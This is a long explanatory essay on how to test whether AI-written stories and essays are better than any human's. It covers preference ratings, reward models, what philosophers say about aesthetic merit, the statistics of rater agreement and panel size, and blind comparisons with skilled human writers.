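# Judging whether AI writing is better than any human's

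## What a claim of superhuman writing has to show

Open-ended writing, such as stories, essays, explanations and speeches, has many possible good answers and no answer key. Language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and then produce their own, now write all of these, and some people think a model does it better than any human, or soon will. Without an answer key, anyone testing this claim has to rely on readers' opinions, the verdicts of programs that imitate readers, or something measurable in people after they have read the text.

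The phrase "better than any human" has at least four meanings, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another. The ordinary methods of judging writing come first here because they limit what anyone could show.

### How people judge writing today

The simplest method is to score each text. A rater (a person who scores texts or chooses between them) gives a text, say, seven out of ten, either overall or against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Raters use the scale differently, so researchers often use a preference comparison instead, in which they show the rater two texts written to the same request and ask which is better. The share of comparisons that a writer or a model wins is its win rate, and the distance of that rate from 50% is the margin, written δ. A model that wins 58 of 100 comparisons has a margin of 8 percentage points. Expert raters, unlike lay raters, have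 professional training in writing. Raters within each group disagree with one another a good deal.

Human raters are slow, so they are often replaced by a model judge, a language model that receives the texts and returns a score or a choice. A person may need hours to read a book before judging a summary of it, as the engineer Chip Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* (2025), while a model needs seconds.

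Outside the laboratory, editors, juries and crowds judge writing all the time. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million of these existing judgments on 2.8 million texts, including story upvotes, book deals, magazine picks and paper acceptances, rather than asking people to compare texts.

The same kinds of verdict also train the models. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to a large file of preference comparisons. For any text x it produces a single number r(x), and a standard formula turns the gap between two such numbers into a predicted chance that raters will prefer text A to text B:

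P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the numbers until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices. If raters pick A over B three times in four, the best-fitting gap r(A) − r(B) is ln 3, or about 1.1. If they split evenly, the gap is zero. The developers then have the writing model produce texts, score them with the reward model, and adjust the writing model to produce texts that score higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback when people make the choices, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback when a model judge makes them.

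Developers often test a writing model by much the same standard they used to train it. And when raters split evenly over a difference in quality, their ratings don't train the model to favor either side.

### Tasks in which a weaker party can check a stronger one

Superhuman performance is easier to verify in chess than in writing. A beginner who knows the rules can recognize checkmate, and so can confirm that a program has beaten the world champion without understanding any of the winning moves. Huyen similarly observes that judging the result of a game is easier than judging the strength of one move in it.

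Formal proof works in a similar way. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. It can check proofs it could not have found. People still have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they meant, but that is a far smaller job. For code, programmers write tests in advance. In Huyen's example, a function should return the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If it returns anything but 5 for 15 and 20, it is wrong, whoever or whatever wrote it.

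All three cases have a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an output succeeded without relying on anyone's opinion. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei uses such cases to explain AI progress in general. He notes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Checking a sudoku takes moments even though solving it takes a long time, and any visitor can tell whether a large website works, though a team spent years building it. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests beforehand. Wei concludes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls the "verifier's law". Andrej Karpathy similarly argued, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), that a model can practise a task if it can start over, make a great many attempts and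 receive a reward for the good ones.

Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. Essays do badly on these. Model judges and reward models supply the speed, scale and ranking, but they don't make people agree on what good writing is, and it is doubtful how closely their scores track quality. Even checking the facts can be slow. Wei gives essays as a case where checking every statement might take longer than writing the essay.

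The philosopher Frank Sibley argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that nobody can write a better checker for an important class of qualities. Words such as "graceful", "delicate" or "tightly knit" apply to a work because of its plainer features, such as its colours or metre, but no list of those features, however long, guarantees that the word applies. The pale colour that makes one picture delicate may ruin another. Sibley thought this was part of what taste is, not a lack of vocabulary that more patient description might fix.

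Spangher and colleagues tried to predict real verdicts with programs alone, with programs plus written criteria applied by a language model, and with a model trained on the texts themselves. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, the programs and written criteria together accounted for at least 85% of the preference the study could capture. In humour, fiction and peer review, the figure ranged from 61% to 85%. The researchers do not claim that the remainder is tacit knowledge in the philosophers' sense, only that they ruled out several more ordinary explanations for it.

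They also suggest that AI may never surpass humans in areas like creative writing, where people can't put so much of their preference into words, but this does not follow from the gap between stated criteria and actual preferences. Their third predictor learned much of what the stated criteria missed from examples. Judges can also prefer one writer to every rival without being able to explain their marks, and human writers have always won prizes from such judges. The gap does make it doubtful that a checklist could certify a winner.

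### Four readings of the claim

"Better than any human" can be read in four ways. On the lay-preference reading, ordinary readers prefer the model's text to the best human texts. On the expert-preference reading, people with professional training in writing prefer it. On the outcome reading, the text has a larger effect than any human text on a stated reader outcome, which is something measured in readers after they read, such as correct answers or a changed opinion. On the hidden-merit reading, the text is better in ways that no present rater can detect.

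A claim that AI writing is better than any human's covers the best human writers, so the right comparison is with the strongest human text available for the same task. A win over hired freelancers, or over the average post on a writing forum, supports a smaller claim. One human writer who reliably matches the model is enough to refute the full claim, while the model's wins support it only for the human texts tested.

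Under the lay-preference reading, a model's writing is superhuman if readers from a stated public, not knowing who wrote what, prefer it to the best human competition in clearly more than half of comparisons, over many different requests. Losses or steady ties would refute the claim. Some blind studies have already found readers choosing a model's text over a human's, so the claim has more early support under this reading than under the others. This reading is also the easiest for a literary critic to dismiss. The philosopher Susan Wolf, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009), observes that most people apparently like *The Da Vinci Code* better than *Middlemarch*. Few people would think this preference settles which novel is better.

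Using expert judges answers that complaint but raises the question of how to identify an expert. David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), admitted that this question was "embarrassing" but insisted that it was a question of fact, because we can investigate whether a person has practice, good sense and freedom from prejudice. The expert-preference reading would gain support if experts recognised in the field chose the model's work over the best human work and largely agreed on why. It would fail if they kept choosing the human work, even if the public preferred the model's.

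A bare majority of experts should be treated with some suspicion, because tastes can differ without anyone being mistaken. Hume noticed that a reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. A 60% win rate among critics might mean that most of them think the model writes somewhat better, or that three in five belong to a school whose taste it suits.

A claim of superhuman writing is most like one about chess when it concerns outcomes, such as how much readers learn. To test it, researchers would choose the outcome before anyone reads, randomly assign readers to the model's explanation or the best human explanation of the same subject, give everyone the same questions, and count the correct answers. Nobody has to judge which text is better, and the person counting doesn't need to be able to write. Preparing the questions in advance is the kind of early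 work that Wei describes for answer keys. The claim fails if any human text helps readers answer as many questions correctly.

Hume supports judging writing by its ends. He held that every work has a purpose (eloquence to persuade, history to instruct, poetry to please) and is more or less perfect according to how well it suits that purpose. But achieving an outcome doesn't always show merit, since a speech may persuade with a lie. Alex King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, imagines an artwork that wins its audience's appreciation by flattering them, and remarks that a more flattering work is surely not a better one for that. A result on the outcome reading therefore shows only how well the writing achieves that outcome, and concluding that the writing is better requires a separate argument.

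On the hidden-merit reading, unlike the others, AI writing is better in ways that present raters cannot recognize. Their ratings therefore cannot confirm the claim, and a tie between AI and human writing would not refute it.

### Why raters cannot rank what they do not notice

The limit on raters is almost a matter of arithmetic. Suppose texts A and B differ only in a way that doesn't change a rater's experience of them. The experimenter hides the authors, shuffles the order and requires a choice. If the rater chooses A with probability p, the probability of choosing B is also p, because swapping the texts changes nothing the rater could respond to. The two probabilities add up to 1, so p is one half.

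When raters split evenly between two texts, adding more raters of the same kind does not help show which text is better. With 10,000 independent comparisons, the experimenter can only establish that the win rate is within about one percentage point of 50%. A reward model that fits those verdicts gives the two texts the same score.

Real texts differ in many respects at once, and raters vote only on the differences they notice, so the better text can lose rather than tie. If the model's story has the subtler structure and the human's has the livelier first page, hasty readers may strongly favor the human's. Hume described such readers as critics without delicacy, who feel only the "grosser and more palpable qualities" of a work and miss the finer touches. An even split can also arise because the texts are equally good, or because raters with opposite tastes cancel one another out, so we can't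 tell the cause from the vote share alone.

Raters can therefore settle the two preference readings, which concern what raters prefer. The limit applies only partly to the outcome reading. A student who cannot tell which of two explanations is clearer may still answer more questions after reading one of them, so a test can reveal a difference that the student's opinion would not. It is still unclear whether the hidden-merit reading describes anything real.

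### Whether merit can exceed what readers see

According to one long tradition in philosophy, merit in writing depends on readers. King defines a response-dependent theory as one in which an object has a certain property because of how that property relates to human responses. On such a theory of colour, an apple is red because people see it as red under normal conditions. Someone who sees it as grey at dusk is wrong, because those conditions aren't normal.

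Hume, the classic source on standards of taste, wrote that beauty belongs entirely to the sentiment of the person who feels it, though certain qualities in objects are fitted by nature to produce that feeling. Tastes differ, yet anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton would seem absurd. Hume reconciled these two facts by asking whose feelings count. His standard is still a human one, the joint verdict of the rare people he called true judges, who combine strong sense and delicate sentiment with practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice.

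Peter Lamarque's *On Not Being Too Formalistic About Aesthetic Value* states the principle more sharply: there is no aesthetic difference without a perceptual or experiential difference, which for literature includes differences in imagination and reflection. A beautiful vase in a closed cupboard stays beautiful only as long as there are people who could see it and would value it. Mohan Matthen's *New Prospects for Aesthetic Hedonism* ties value even more closely to the responses of the artist's intended audience, so two objects alike in themselves can differ in value for audiences from different cultures.

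The best argument on this side is a challenge to say what makes one story ending better than another if no reader, however practised or patient, would ever experience the two differently. Lamarque contrasts aesthetic value with the value of food, and the contrast can be taken further than he takes it. Bread nourishes people who know nothing about nutrition, so food can have value that the people eating it don't notice. But a poem does good *as a poem* only by being experienced, so a merit that nobody ever experiences does no good. An explanation is more like bread, since it may leave readers understanding more than they realise. In that case, though, the merit shows up in what readers can do afterwards, which turns the claim into the outcome reading.

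Lamarque argues that what people believe about a thing shapes their experience of it. He borrows Kant's story of a host who hides a boy in a thicket to imitate a nightingale. The guests are delighted until they learn the truth, and then they can't bear to listen. On Lamarque's view, the delighted guests were experiencing the song incorrectly. If he is right, a reader who thinks a human wrote a model's memoir may also be experiencing it incorrectly. Hiding the author would then protect the test from prejudice but also remove a fact that belongs to a correct reading. Hume wants the critic to set aside any friendship or enmity with the author, which favors hiding the author's identity, at least where personal feeling is concerned. Anyone who claims that a model's writing is superhuman should say whether the claim is about informed or uninformed readers.

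Philosophers on the other side emphasise how much readers miss. Sibley pointed out that people with good eyesight, hearing and understanding can still fail to see that a work is balanced or moving, and that critics can often help them see it by talking about the work. The critic mentions a line break or a repeated image, and the listener comes to see what the critic saw. Arnold Isenberg, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, called such remarks "directions for perceiving". They tell the listener where to look rather than serving as premises in an argument. When the listener then sees the quality, it is natural to say that it was there beforehand.

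Wordsworth thought great writers had to create the taste by which they would be judged. In lines that The Marginalian (2018) reprints, he wrote that "to create taste is to call forth and bestow power", and that the reader cannot be carried along like a dead weight. A poet of that kind would expect to do badly with the first raters. Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* sold poorly when it appeared in 1851, and critics gave it its present standing only in the twentieth century. If merit were simply what current readers felt, the book would have become better without any change to its text.

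That example refutes only a crude version of response-dependence. A Humean can say that the novel would always have pleased a true judge and that true judges were scarce in 1851. A deeper objection is that a book's merit seems to explain the pleasure it gives, not the other way round. Monroe Beardsley, trying to allow for bad readers, defined a work's aesthetic value by the gratification it can give "when correctly and completely experienced". Suppose, then, that a fully informed reader gets more pleasure from *Middlemarch* than from *The Da Vinci Code*. Wolf argues that this is presumably because the reader grasps the better structure and prose, the subtler characters and the deeper insight. But that sounds like saying that the reader enjoys the book more because it is better, and if the pleasure comes from the merit, the merit can hardly consist in the pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia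 of Philosophy adds that if pleasure were the whole point, someone who overrates a thriller and enjoys it hugely would have a reason to stay ignorant.

Defenders answer the first of these by saying that structure and prose are just the features that please an informed reader, and that there is no further fact of merit beyond them. King describes a more flexible position, on which a thing is beautiful if it would be *fitting* to appreciate it, whether or not people do. This accommodates the flattering artwork and allows that a great many normal people in normal conditions may be mistaken. But "fitting" is itself a term of value, and the theory doesn't say what makes a response fitting.

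On claims about AI, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The cases that favour unseen merit, the critic's lesson and the neglected novel, all end with human readers seeing it, and they could hardly end otherwise, since nobody can cite a masterpiece that no one has ever recognised. So they support merit that *present* readers miss, which Hume's theory also allows, because his true judges may not have appeared yet. On Lamarque's principle, merit beyond all possible human readers is a contradiction, and a text that only other machines could relish would have no aesthetic value. A fittingness theory that treats fit as a basic fact might allow such merit. But no reading experiment could decide between these two views, and an advocate who falls back on merit of this kind has given up on showing it to any reader.

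The more modest version of the claim can be tested. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a cask of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Books seldom offer such physical proof. The closest substitute is to point out the supposed merit and see whether readers who had split evenly now find it for themselves, since Hume also says that many people can relish a fine stroke once somebody shows it to them. But Sibley warns that a person who cannot see delicacy is easy to fool, because he can't tell when someone wrongly calls a thing delicate and explains why. To make the test fair, testers would therefore need to praise the human text with equal skill and check whether the newly taught readers can pick out the same quality in new texts without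 prompting.

Anyone who holds the hidden-merit reading should also say in advance which readers they expect to see the difference, and after how much teaching. Otherwise they can blame any tie on readers who are not yet good enough, and no result would count against the claim.

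## Choosing raters and measuring how far they agree

Testing a claim requires people to read the texts, and those people will disagree. How much they disagree determines how many raters the test needs and how well any judge, human or machine, can match their verdicts. The cause of the disagreement matters just as much, because extra raters can correct for misreading or fatigue but not for differences in what people want from a story.

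### Agreement beyond chance

Two people tossing coins over pairs of stories would agree half the time, so researchers usually report agreement with chance taken out. The commonest measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa, written κ. Suppose two raters read the same 100 pairs, each consisting of a model's story and a human's, and choose as follows:

| | Rater 2 picks the model | Rater 2 picks the human | Total |
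|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks the model | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Rater 1 picks the human | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 35 + 30 = 65 pairs. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, they would both pick the model on 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5% of pairs and both pick the human on 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5%, which makes 50% by luck. Kappa is the agreement above luck, divided by the most there could have been:

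κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30

Kappa's correction for chance agreement grows when verdicts are lopsided. Two raters who each fail 90% of stories at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), which gives a kappa of zero. For the same reason, a low kappa doesn't invalidate a win rate. If every reader has a 61% chance of picking the model, whatever the pair, kappa is zero even though the public clearly leans towards the model.

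Fleiss' kappa does the same job for three or more raters. Krippendorff's alpha (α) is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing verdicts, and on a ten-point scale it can treat 7 against 8 as a smaller disagreement than 2 against 9. Some studies instead report a correlation between raters' scores, which does not show whether one rater is consistently harsher than another. As a rough guide, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) calls a value of 0.80 or more high, 0.40 to 0.79 moderate and anything less low.

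### How far readers of writing agree

Educated readers can disagree about nearly every piece of writing they are given. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 distinguished readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and none received fewer than five.

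The median correlation between pairs of readers was 0.31. If each grade is the sum of a part that all readers share and a part specific to one reader, the shared part accounts for about 31% of the variation. That fits the researchers' finding that more than half of the variation was random or came from individual preferences. They still found substantial agreement on general merit. The readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, which suggests that the teachers' standard was the closest to a common one.

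Diederich and his co-authors wanted to see how much graders disagree when nobody controls the grading. Narrower questions and more uniform readers reduce that disagreement somewhat. In *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), ten creative writing experts judged 48 short stories, 12 from *The New Yorker* and 36 written by language models of the time. Four taught creative writing at universities, two were literary agents and four were writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree. Three experts read each story without knowing who wrote it and answered 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ending felt earned, giving a written reason for each answer.

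Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.41 over the 14 tests. It was lowest, at 0.27, for whether the story held together and whether it balanced scene and summary. It reached 0.48 for the ending and 0.66 for whether an average reader would get an original idea from the story. When Chakrabarty and colleagues counted how many of the 14 tests a story passed, the experts' counts correlated at 0.69. Two experts might fail a story on different tests and still give it about the same total.

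These figures probably overstate how well the experts agree, because the stories were so unequal. The *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the tests and the models' stories between 9% and 30%, so an expert who could only tell the two groups apart would still agree well with the others. A claim of superhuman writing depends on texts near the top of the range, where the differences are smaller and agreement is harder. The agreement researchers measured on stories of mixed quality therefore doesn't carry over to comparisons between two excellent ones.

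For a wider view, Spangher and colleagues searched the literature for measurements of human agreement on 1,270 criteria that people use to judge fiction, jokes, news, peer reviews and other writing. They found a relevant measurement for 716 of them. Agreement was high for 5% of these, moderate for 44% and low for 51%. The low share leans heavily on the 14-question study, and many measurements match the criterion only loosely, so the percentages are approximate. The individual results are more informative:

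| What people judged | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction: whether a narrator is unreliable | Experts, 817 texts | κ = 0.71 to 0.75 |
| Fiction: how suspenseful each sentence is | 5 readers, 200 stories | α = 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Fiction: what motivates a character | Crowd workers | α = 0.24 to 0.31 |
| Argument: which statements are an essay's major claims | 3 annotators, 80 essays | κ = 0.88 |
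| Argument: how good the argument is | 7 raters | α = 0.22 at most |
| Humour: which senses of a word make a pun | 2 judges, 1,652 puns | α = 0.78 |
| Humour: how funny a short text is | 20 raters a text, 10,000 texts | α = 0.12 |
| Humour: how funny a text is, according to joke writers | 7 joke writers, 80 texts | α = 0.40 |
| Humour: how original a joke is | 3 comedians, 240 jokes | κ = 0.19 |

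People agree fairly well when they have to find something in a text and much less when they have to say how good it is. They can nearly always point to an essay's main claim, but they hardly agree on whether the essay argues well for it. Training also raises agreement, since almost all the high values in the literature come from coders who worked from a fixed codebook. That is encouraging for anyone writing a rubric, but a high kappa may come from a question that is easy to answer consistently and has little to do with merit.

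Pooled ratings inflate the published figures too. If r is the agreement between single raters, the reliability of an average over k of them is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In one of the experiments that Spangher and colleagues list, 66 listeners judged how sarcastic a synthetic voice sounded. The same ratings gave an agreement of 0.15 for single listeners and 0.92 for the average of all 66. When ten poets rated the creativity of 205 poems, their pooled agreement was 0.83, but by the formula that corresponds to only about 0.33 between one poet and another. This is almost exactly the level of agreement among Diederich's lawyers, scientists and teachers on freshman essays.

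### Where lay and expert readers part

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of expert and lay readers on the same texts. MFA-trained writers and language models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Some of the models' excerpts came from models given instructions and examples, and others from a model that the researchers had trained further on the author's complete works. In the study's first version, 28 expert readers from MFA programmes and 131 lay readers recruited online chose between a human's excerpt and a model's without knowing which was which. They chose once for fidelity to the author's style and once for quality of writing.

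On quality, the experts' kappa was 0.41 for the first kind of excerpt and 0.67 for the second, while the lay readers' was 0.15 and 0.07. On style, the experts' kappa was 0.58 and 0.54, and the lay readers' was 0.12 and 0.22. The two groups also tended to make opposite judgments about the quality of the excerpts from instructed models. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected the lay readers to agree less because they considered lay tastes in literature diverse.

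The experts may have seen something the lay readers missed, but their higher kappa can't establish it, because people who learned the same rules from similar teachers will agree whether or not the rules are good. In this study the human writers also had MFA training, so the expert readers shared a background with the human writers but not with the AI. Experts also don't always agree more than lay readers do. On the quality of news summaries, Spangher and colleagues list an alpha of 0.49 for crowd workers and 0.41 for experts.

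Lay readers can also agree with one another while rejecting what editors choose. In *Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation* (Lamb, Brown and Clarke, 2015), non-experts judged 90 poems using several published methods for scoring creativity, and preferred the novices' poems to the professionals'. According to *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025), thirty of the poems came from *Poetry*, probably the leading poetry magazine in English, and thirty from magazines that pay five to ten dollars a poem. The researchers took the other thirty from a beginners' section of an open website, choosing poems that had received no praise there.

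The non-experts' ratings of quality correlated with the rank of the venue at −0.33, and their ratings of the poet's skill at −0.35. Careless raters would have produced correlations near zero, so these judges were responding to something real in the poems but valuing it in the opposite way from the editors. Their ratings of novelty correlated with venue rank at +0.38, so they did notice one quality that the editors presumably prized.

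Sawicki and colleagues treat a poem's venue as the correct answer about its quality, and compare this to judging a research paper by its journal. Venue is a reasonable guide to what poetry editors think, but a magazine's selection is also the judgment of a few expert readers. The experiment can therefore show that the crowd disagreed with the editors, but not that it was wrong about the poems. If a superhuman claim means that lay readers prefer the AI's writing, the crowd's verdict would be the result.

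### The ceiling that disagreement puts on a judge

Researchers often score a new judge, such as a language model, by how often it matches human verdicts. If the humans disagree among themselves, no judge can match all of them, and the best achievable score is the human ceiling. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, work one out for graphic designs made by image generators. Their data contain no writing, but the arithmetic would be the same for essays. Five professional designers compared each pair of designs, and for a pair on which v_A of them chose A and v_B chose B, out of R designers in all, the formula is

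ceiling = max(v_A, v_B) / R

A unanimous pair scores 1, a 4–1 split scores 0.8 and a 3–2 split scores 0.6. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%, so the average is 0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 0.741. A judge that always sided with the majority would therefore match a randomly chosen designer's verdict 74.1% of the time, which is the highest rate possible because no other answer would match more designers on any pair.

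Zhu and colleagues describe the 0.741 figure as a leave-one-out ceiling, meaning the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. But the formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority, so five people tossing coins would score 0.69. With that vote left out and ties counted as half, a 3–2 split scores only 0.3, coin-tossers score exactly 0.50 and the designers score about 0.60. A single designer therefore predicts colleagues' choices much less accurately than 0.741 suggests.

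The right ceiling also depends on what the judge has to match. A judge could in principle match the panel's majority verdict every time, but a 3–2 vote might easily have gone the other way with different designers. Zhu and colleagues therefore calculate a second ceiling of 0.767, which assumes a perfect score on the clearer pairs and chance accuracy on the 3–2 splits. They regard accuracy above 0.78 on these data as a sign of a problem, such as test answers leaking into the training data.

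A judge with better taste than the raters can't score above the ceiling and may well score below it, because its score drops each time it correctly disagrees with the majority. Spangher and colleagues saw something similar using a consensus of language models in place of people. On rules that a program could check, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was more accurate than the strongest model in the group, yet it agreed with the group's consensus less than the leading members did. Agreement with human raters can therefore show that a judge is about as good as they are, but not that it is better.

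### What a panel of nine can correct

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to take a vote. Suppose that in each pair one text really is better, that every rater picks it with the same probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.65, which gives (2p − 1)² = 0.30 and p ≈ 0.77

So if two raters agree on 65% of pairs, like the two in the table at the start, each is right about 77% of the time. A panel of nine such raters is right when at least five of them vote correctly, which happens about 97% of the time.

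The equation has a second solution at p ≈ 0.23. Raters who are usually wrong agree with one another exactly as often as raters who are usually right, so the agreement figure can't distinguish the two groups. With nine raters who are usually wrong, the majority would pick the worse text 97% of the time. If the editors of *Poetry* had the correct standard, the raters that Lamb and her co-authors recruited were closer to the group that is usually wrong, and adding more of them would have made the majority more likely to choose the worse text.

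It matters just as much that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose that in one pair out of ten, the worse text has a showy opening that wins over every rater, and none of them can see what makes the other text better. They all agree on those pairs, and they are all wrong. If two raters agree on 65% of pairs overall, they must agree on about 61% of the ordinary pairs, which means each is right on about 74% of those. A majority vote of nine such raters would get 94% of the ordinary pairs right and none of the deceptive ones, or about 85% of all pairs. A thousand raters would get 90%, and adding more wouldn't help. An experimenter who knew only the 65% figure would expect the panel of nine to get 97% right and would have no reason to suspect that the raters shared an error.

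Raters who come from one course, one website or one decade are likely to share a blind spot. Mixing backgrounds helps if the groups miss different things, but it can't remove a limit that all human readers share.

The calculation also assumes that one text in each pair is better for everybody. Suppose that 77% of readers prefer plain prose, 23% prefer ornate prose, and every pair contains one text of each kind. Even if every reader always chooses according to their taste, two readers picked at random still agree 65% of the time, since 0.77² + 0.23² is about 0.65. The majority of a nine-reader panel still picks the plain text 97% of the time, but this only shows which taste is more common.

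### Disagreement as taste

Some researchers think this second picture is closer to the truth about literature. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue that studies of AI writing contradict one another largely because their readers value different things, and that averaging the ratings discards this information. They combined five existing sets of judgments, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, coherence and swings of emotion. They then trained a separate statistical model for each reader, which used the differences between two stories' features to predict which story that reader would rate higher.

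The readers fell into two groups when compared by which features mattered most to them. One group, mostly lay people, gave weight to readability and richness of language. The other, mainly experts, responded more to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and the emotional course of the story. On this view, a model's story does well when its features suit the person reading it, so it has no single score.

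The evidence fits that view but doesn't settle it. Lay readers and experts mostly judged different collections. Business students rated film synopses, for instance, while critics rated stories from *The New Yorker*. Some of the apparent difference between readers may therefore come from the texts. The method also ranks features by how much they help predict a reader's choices, without showing whether the reader likes or dislikes them. Two readers who care a great deal about sentence length could look alike even if one likes long sentences and the other hates them.

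Older studies of essay grading disagree about how strong such groups are. Diederich and colleagues found five "schools of thought" among their 53 readers, which accounted for most of the systematic differences in grading. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950), Torgerson and Green found a large common factor among 20 readers, and three weak groupings that they thought might be due to chance. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the 20 all read English essays, while the 53 came from six fields. Even in the larger study, random error and individual quirks accounted for more than half the variation, and the schools could explain only part of the rest.

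Zhu and colleagues tried to distinguish noise from rival tastes by looking for cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and yet C to A. Raters who answer at random produce a cycle for about 21% of prompts, and a mixture of incompatible tastes should produce more. The designers' rates ranged from 6% to 15%, and the researchers concluded that the designers had a weak common ranking with individual noise added. But the test can't rule out the simplest kind of split. If three designers share one consistent taste and two share the opposite one, the three win every vote, so the majority ranking contains no cycles and the panel appears to agree.

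A more direct way to tell differences in taste from random error is to check who dissents. If raters share a standard but make random errors, the dissenter will change from one comparison to the next, and a rater shown the same pair a month later will sometimes switch. If their tastes differ, the same people will keep dissenting and make the same choices again. In each of the two panels that supplied the design data, one designer was regularly among the two who disagreed most, on nearly all the criteria. That looks more like a consistent difference in taste or skill than random error, and a simple majority vote would hide it.

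### Settling the panel before the test

Raters should be a sample of the stated public if the claim is about lay preference, and recognised experts if it is about expert preference. The experts should include some who did not train alongside the human competitors. A mix of novelists, editors, agents and critics would probably agree less than a panel of MFA students, but agreement among them would be stronger evidence.

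The less raters agree, the more of them each pair needs. On the assumptions behind the panel of nine, raters with a kappa of 0.41 need a panel of about seven for the majority to be right at least 97% of the time. At 0.15 it takes about 23 raters, and at 0.07 about 49. Existing expert panels are in the same range. Sawicki and colleagues report an average of about ten experts for the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which experts rate creative work independently and without set criteria. The tester should measure agreement on texts as close in quality as those in the real contest, and show each rater a few pairs twice.

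Testers have to choose whose standard counts, because no calculation can settle it. If 70% of lay readers choose the model's stories and 70% of experts choose the human's, a panel with equal numbers of each will be tied, even though neither group was evenly split. Testers can avoid this by choosing the deciding group in advance and publishing each group's results separately, along with every rater's choices, so that a critic who trusts different readers can recount the votes.

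## Comparing a model with skilled human writers in blind tests

After choosing the panel, the tester needs texts for it to judge. The result depends on who writes the human entries, how many texts there are, how long they are, and whether raters can tell which ones a machine wrote.

### Who writes the human entries

The human writers in published tests range from undergraduates to bestselling novelists. Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *I, ChatGPT*, gave 100 students at a German university 50 minutes to write a story of up to 400 words for course credit. For their author-imitation study, Chakrabarty and colleagues hired writers from leading American MFA programmes, paid them $75 per excerpt and set no time limit. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, compared two ChatGPT stories with one by Alberto Moravia, one of the best-known Italian novelists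 of the last century. The fantasy novelist Lawrence (2025) ran a blind test in which he and three colleagues, including Robin Hobb, wrote the human entries. Together, the four have sold about 15 million books.

A published story by a famous writer sets a high standard, but some raters may recognise it, and the model may have trained on it. The author also wrote it for other readers and without a prompt, while the model can tailor its story to the tester's request. A commissioned story avoids these problems, but a good writer who is busy with other work may not do their best for $75.

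Testers also have to decide whether to compare the model with typical human writing or with the best. In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos had 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing rank different endings to 25 Japanese stories. AI reduced the variation in quality more than it raised the level. A model like that could beat most human writers and still lose to the best one nearly every time, so beating most writers wouldn't show that it is superhuman.

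A fairer test of that claim would give each request to several strong writers, have one panel pick the best human answer, and have a second panel compare it with the model's. The second panel matters because a text that wins one vote usually owes part of its lead to luck. The tester also needs a rule for choosing the model's entry, and the simplest is to take its first output. If a person reads fifty outputs and enters the best, the raters are partly judging that person's taste.

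### Hiding the author

People rated creative writing lower once they learned that AI had written all or part of it, in experiments described in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The researchers' attempts to reduce this prejudice made little difference. *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026), in the university's alumni magazine, reports that readers found such writing less authentic and less enjoyable even when the words were identical. An AI label lowered ratings whether a person or AI had written the story, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024).

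Believing that AI wrote a story can easily affect readers' scores more than the text does. Appel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which readers of the same stories felt 0.44 to 0.45 standard deviations less absorbed if they believed AI had written them. In their own test, the difference between stories actually written by humans and by AI was 0.21, so in an open contest between those stories, the label would have affected the scores more than the writing. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random reader from the higher-scoring group gives a higher score than a random reader from the other group about 62% of the time when the gap is 0.45, and about 56% of the time when it is 0.21.

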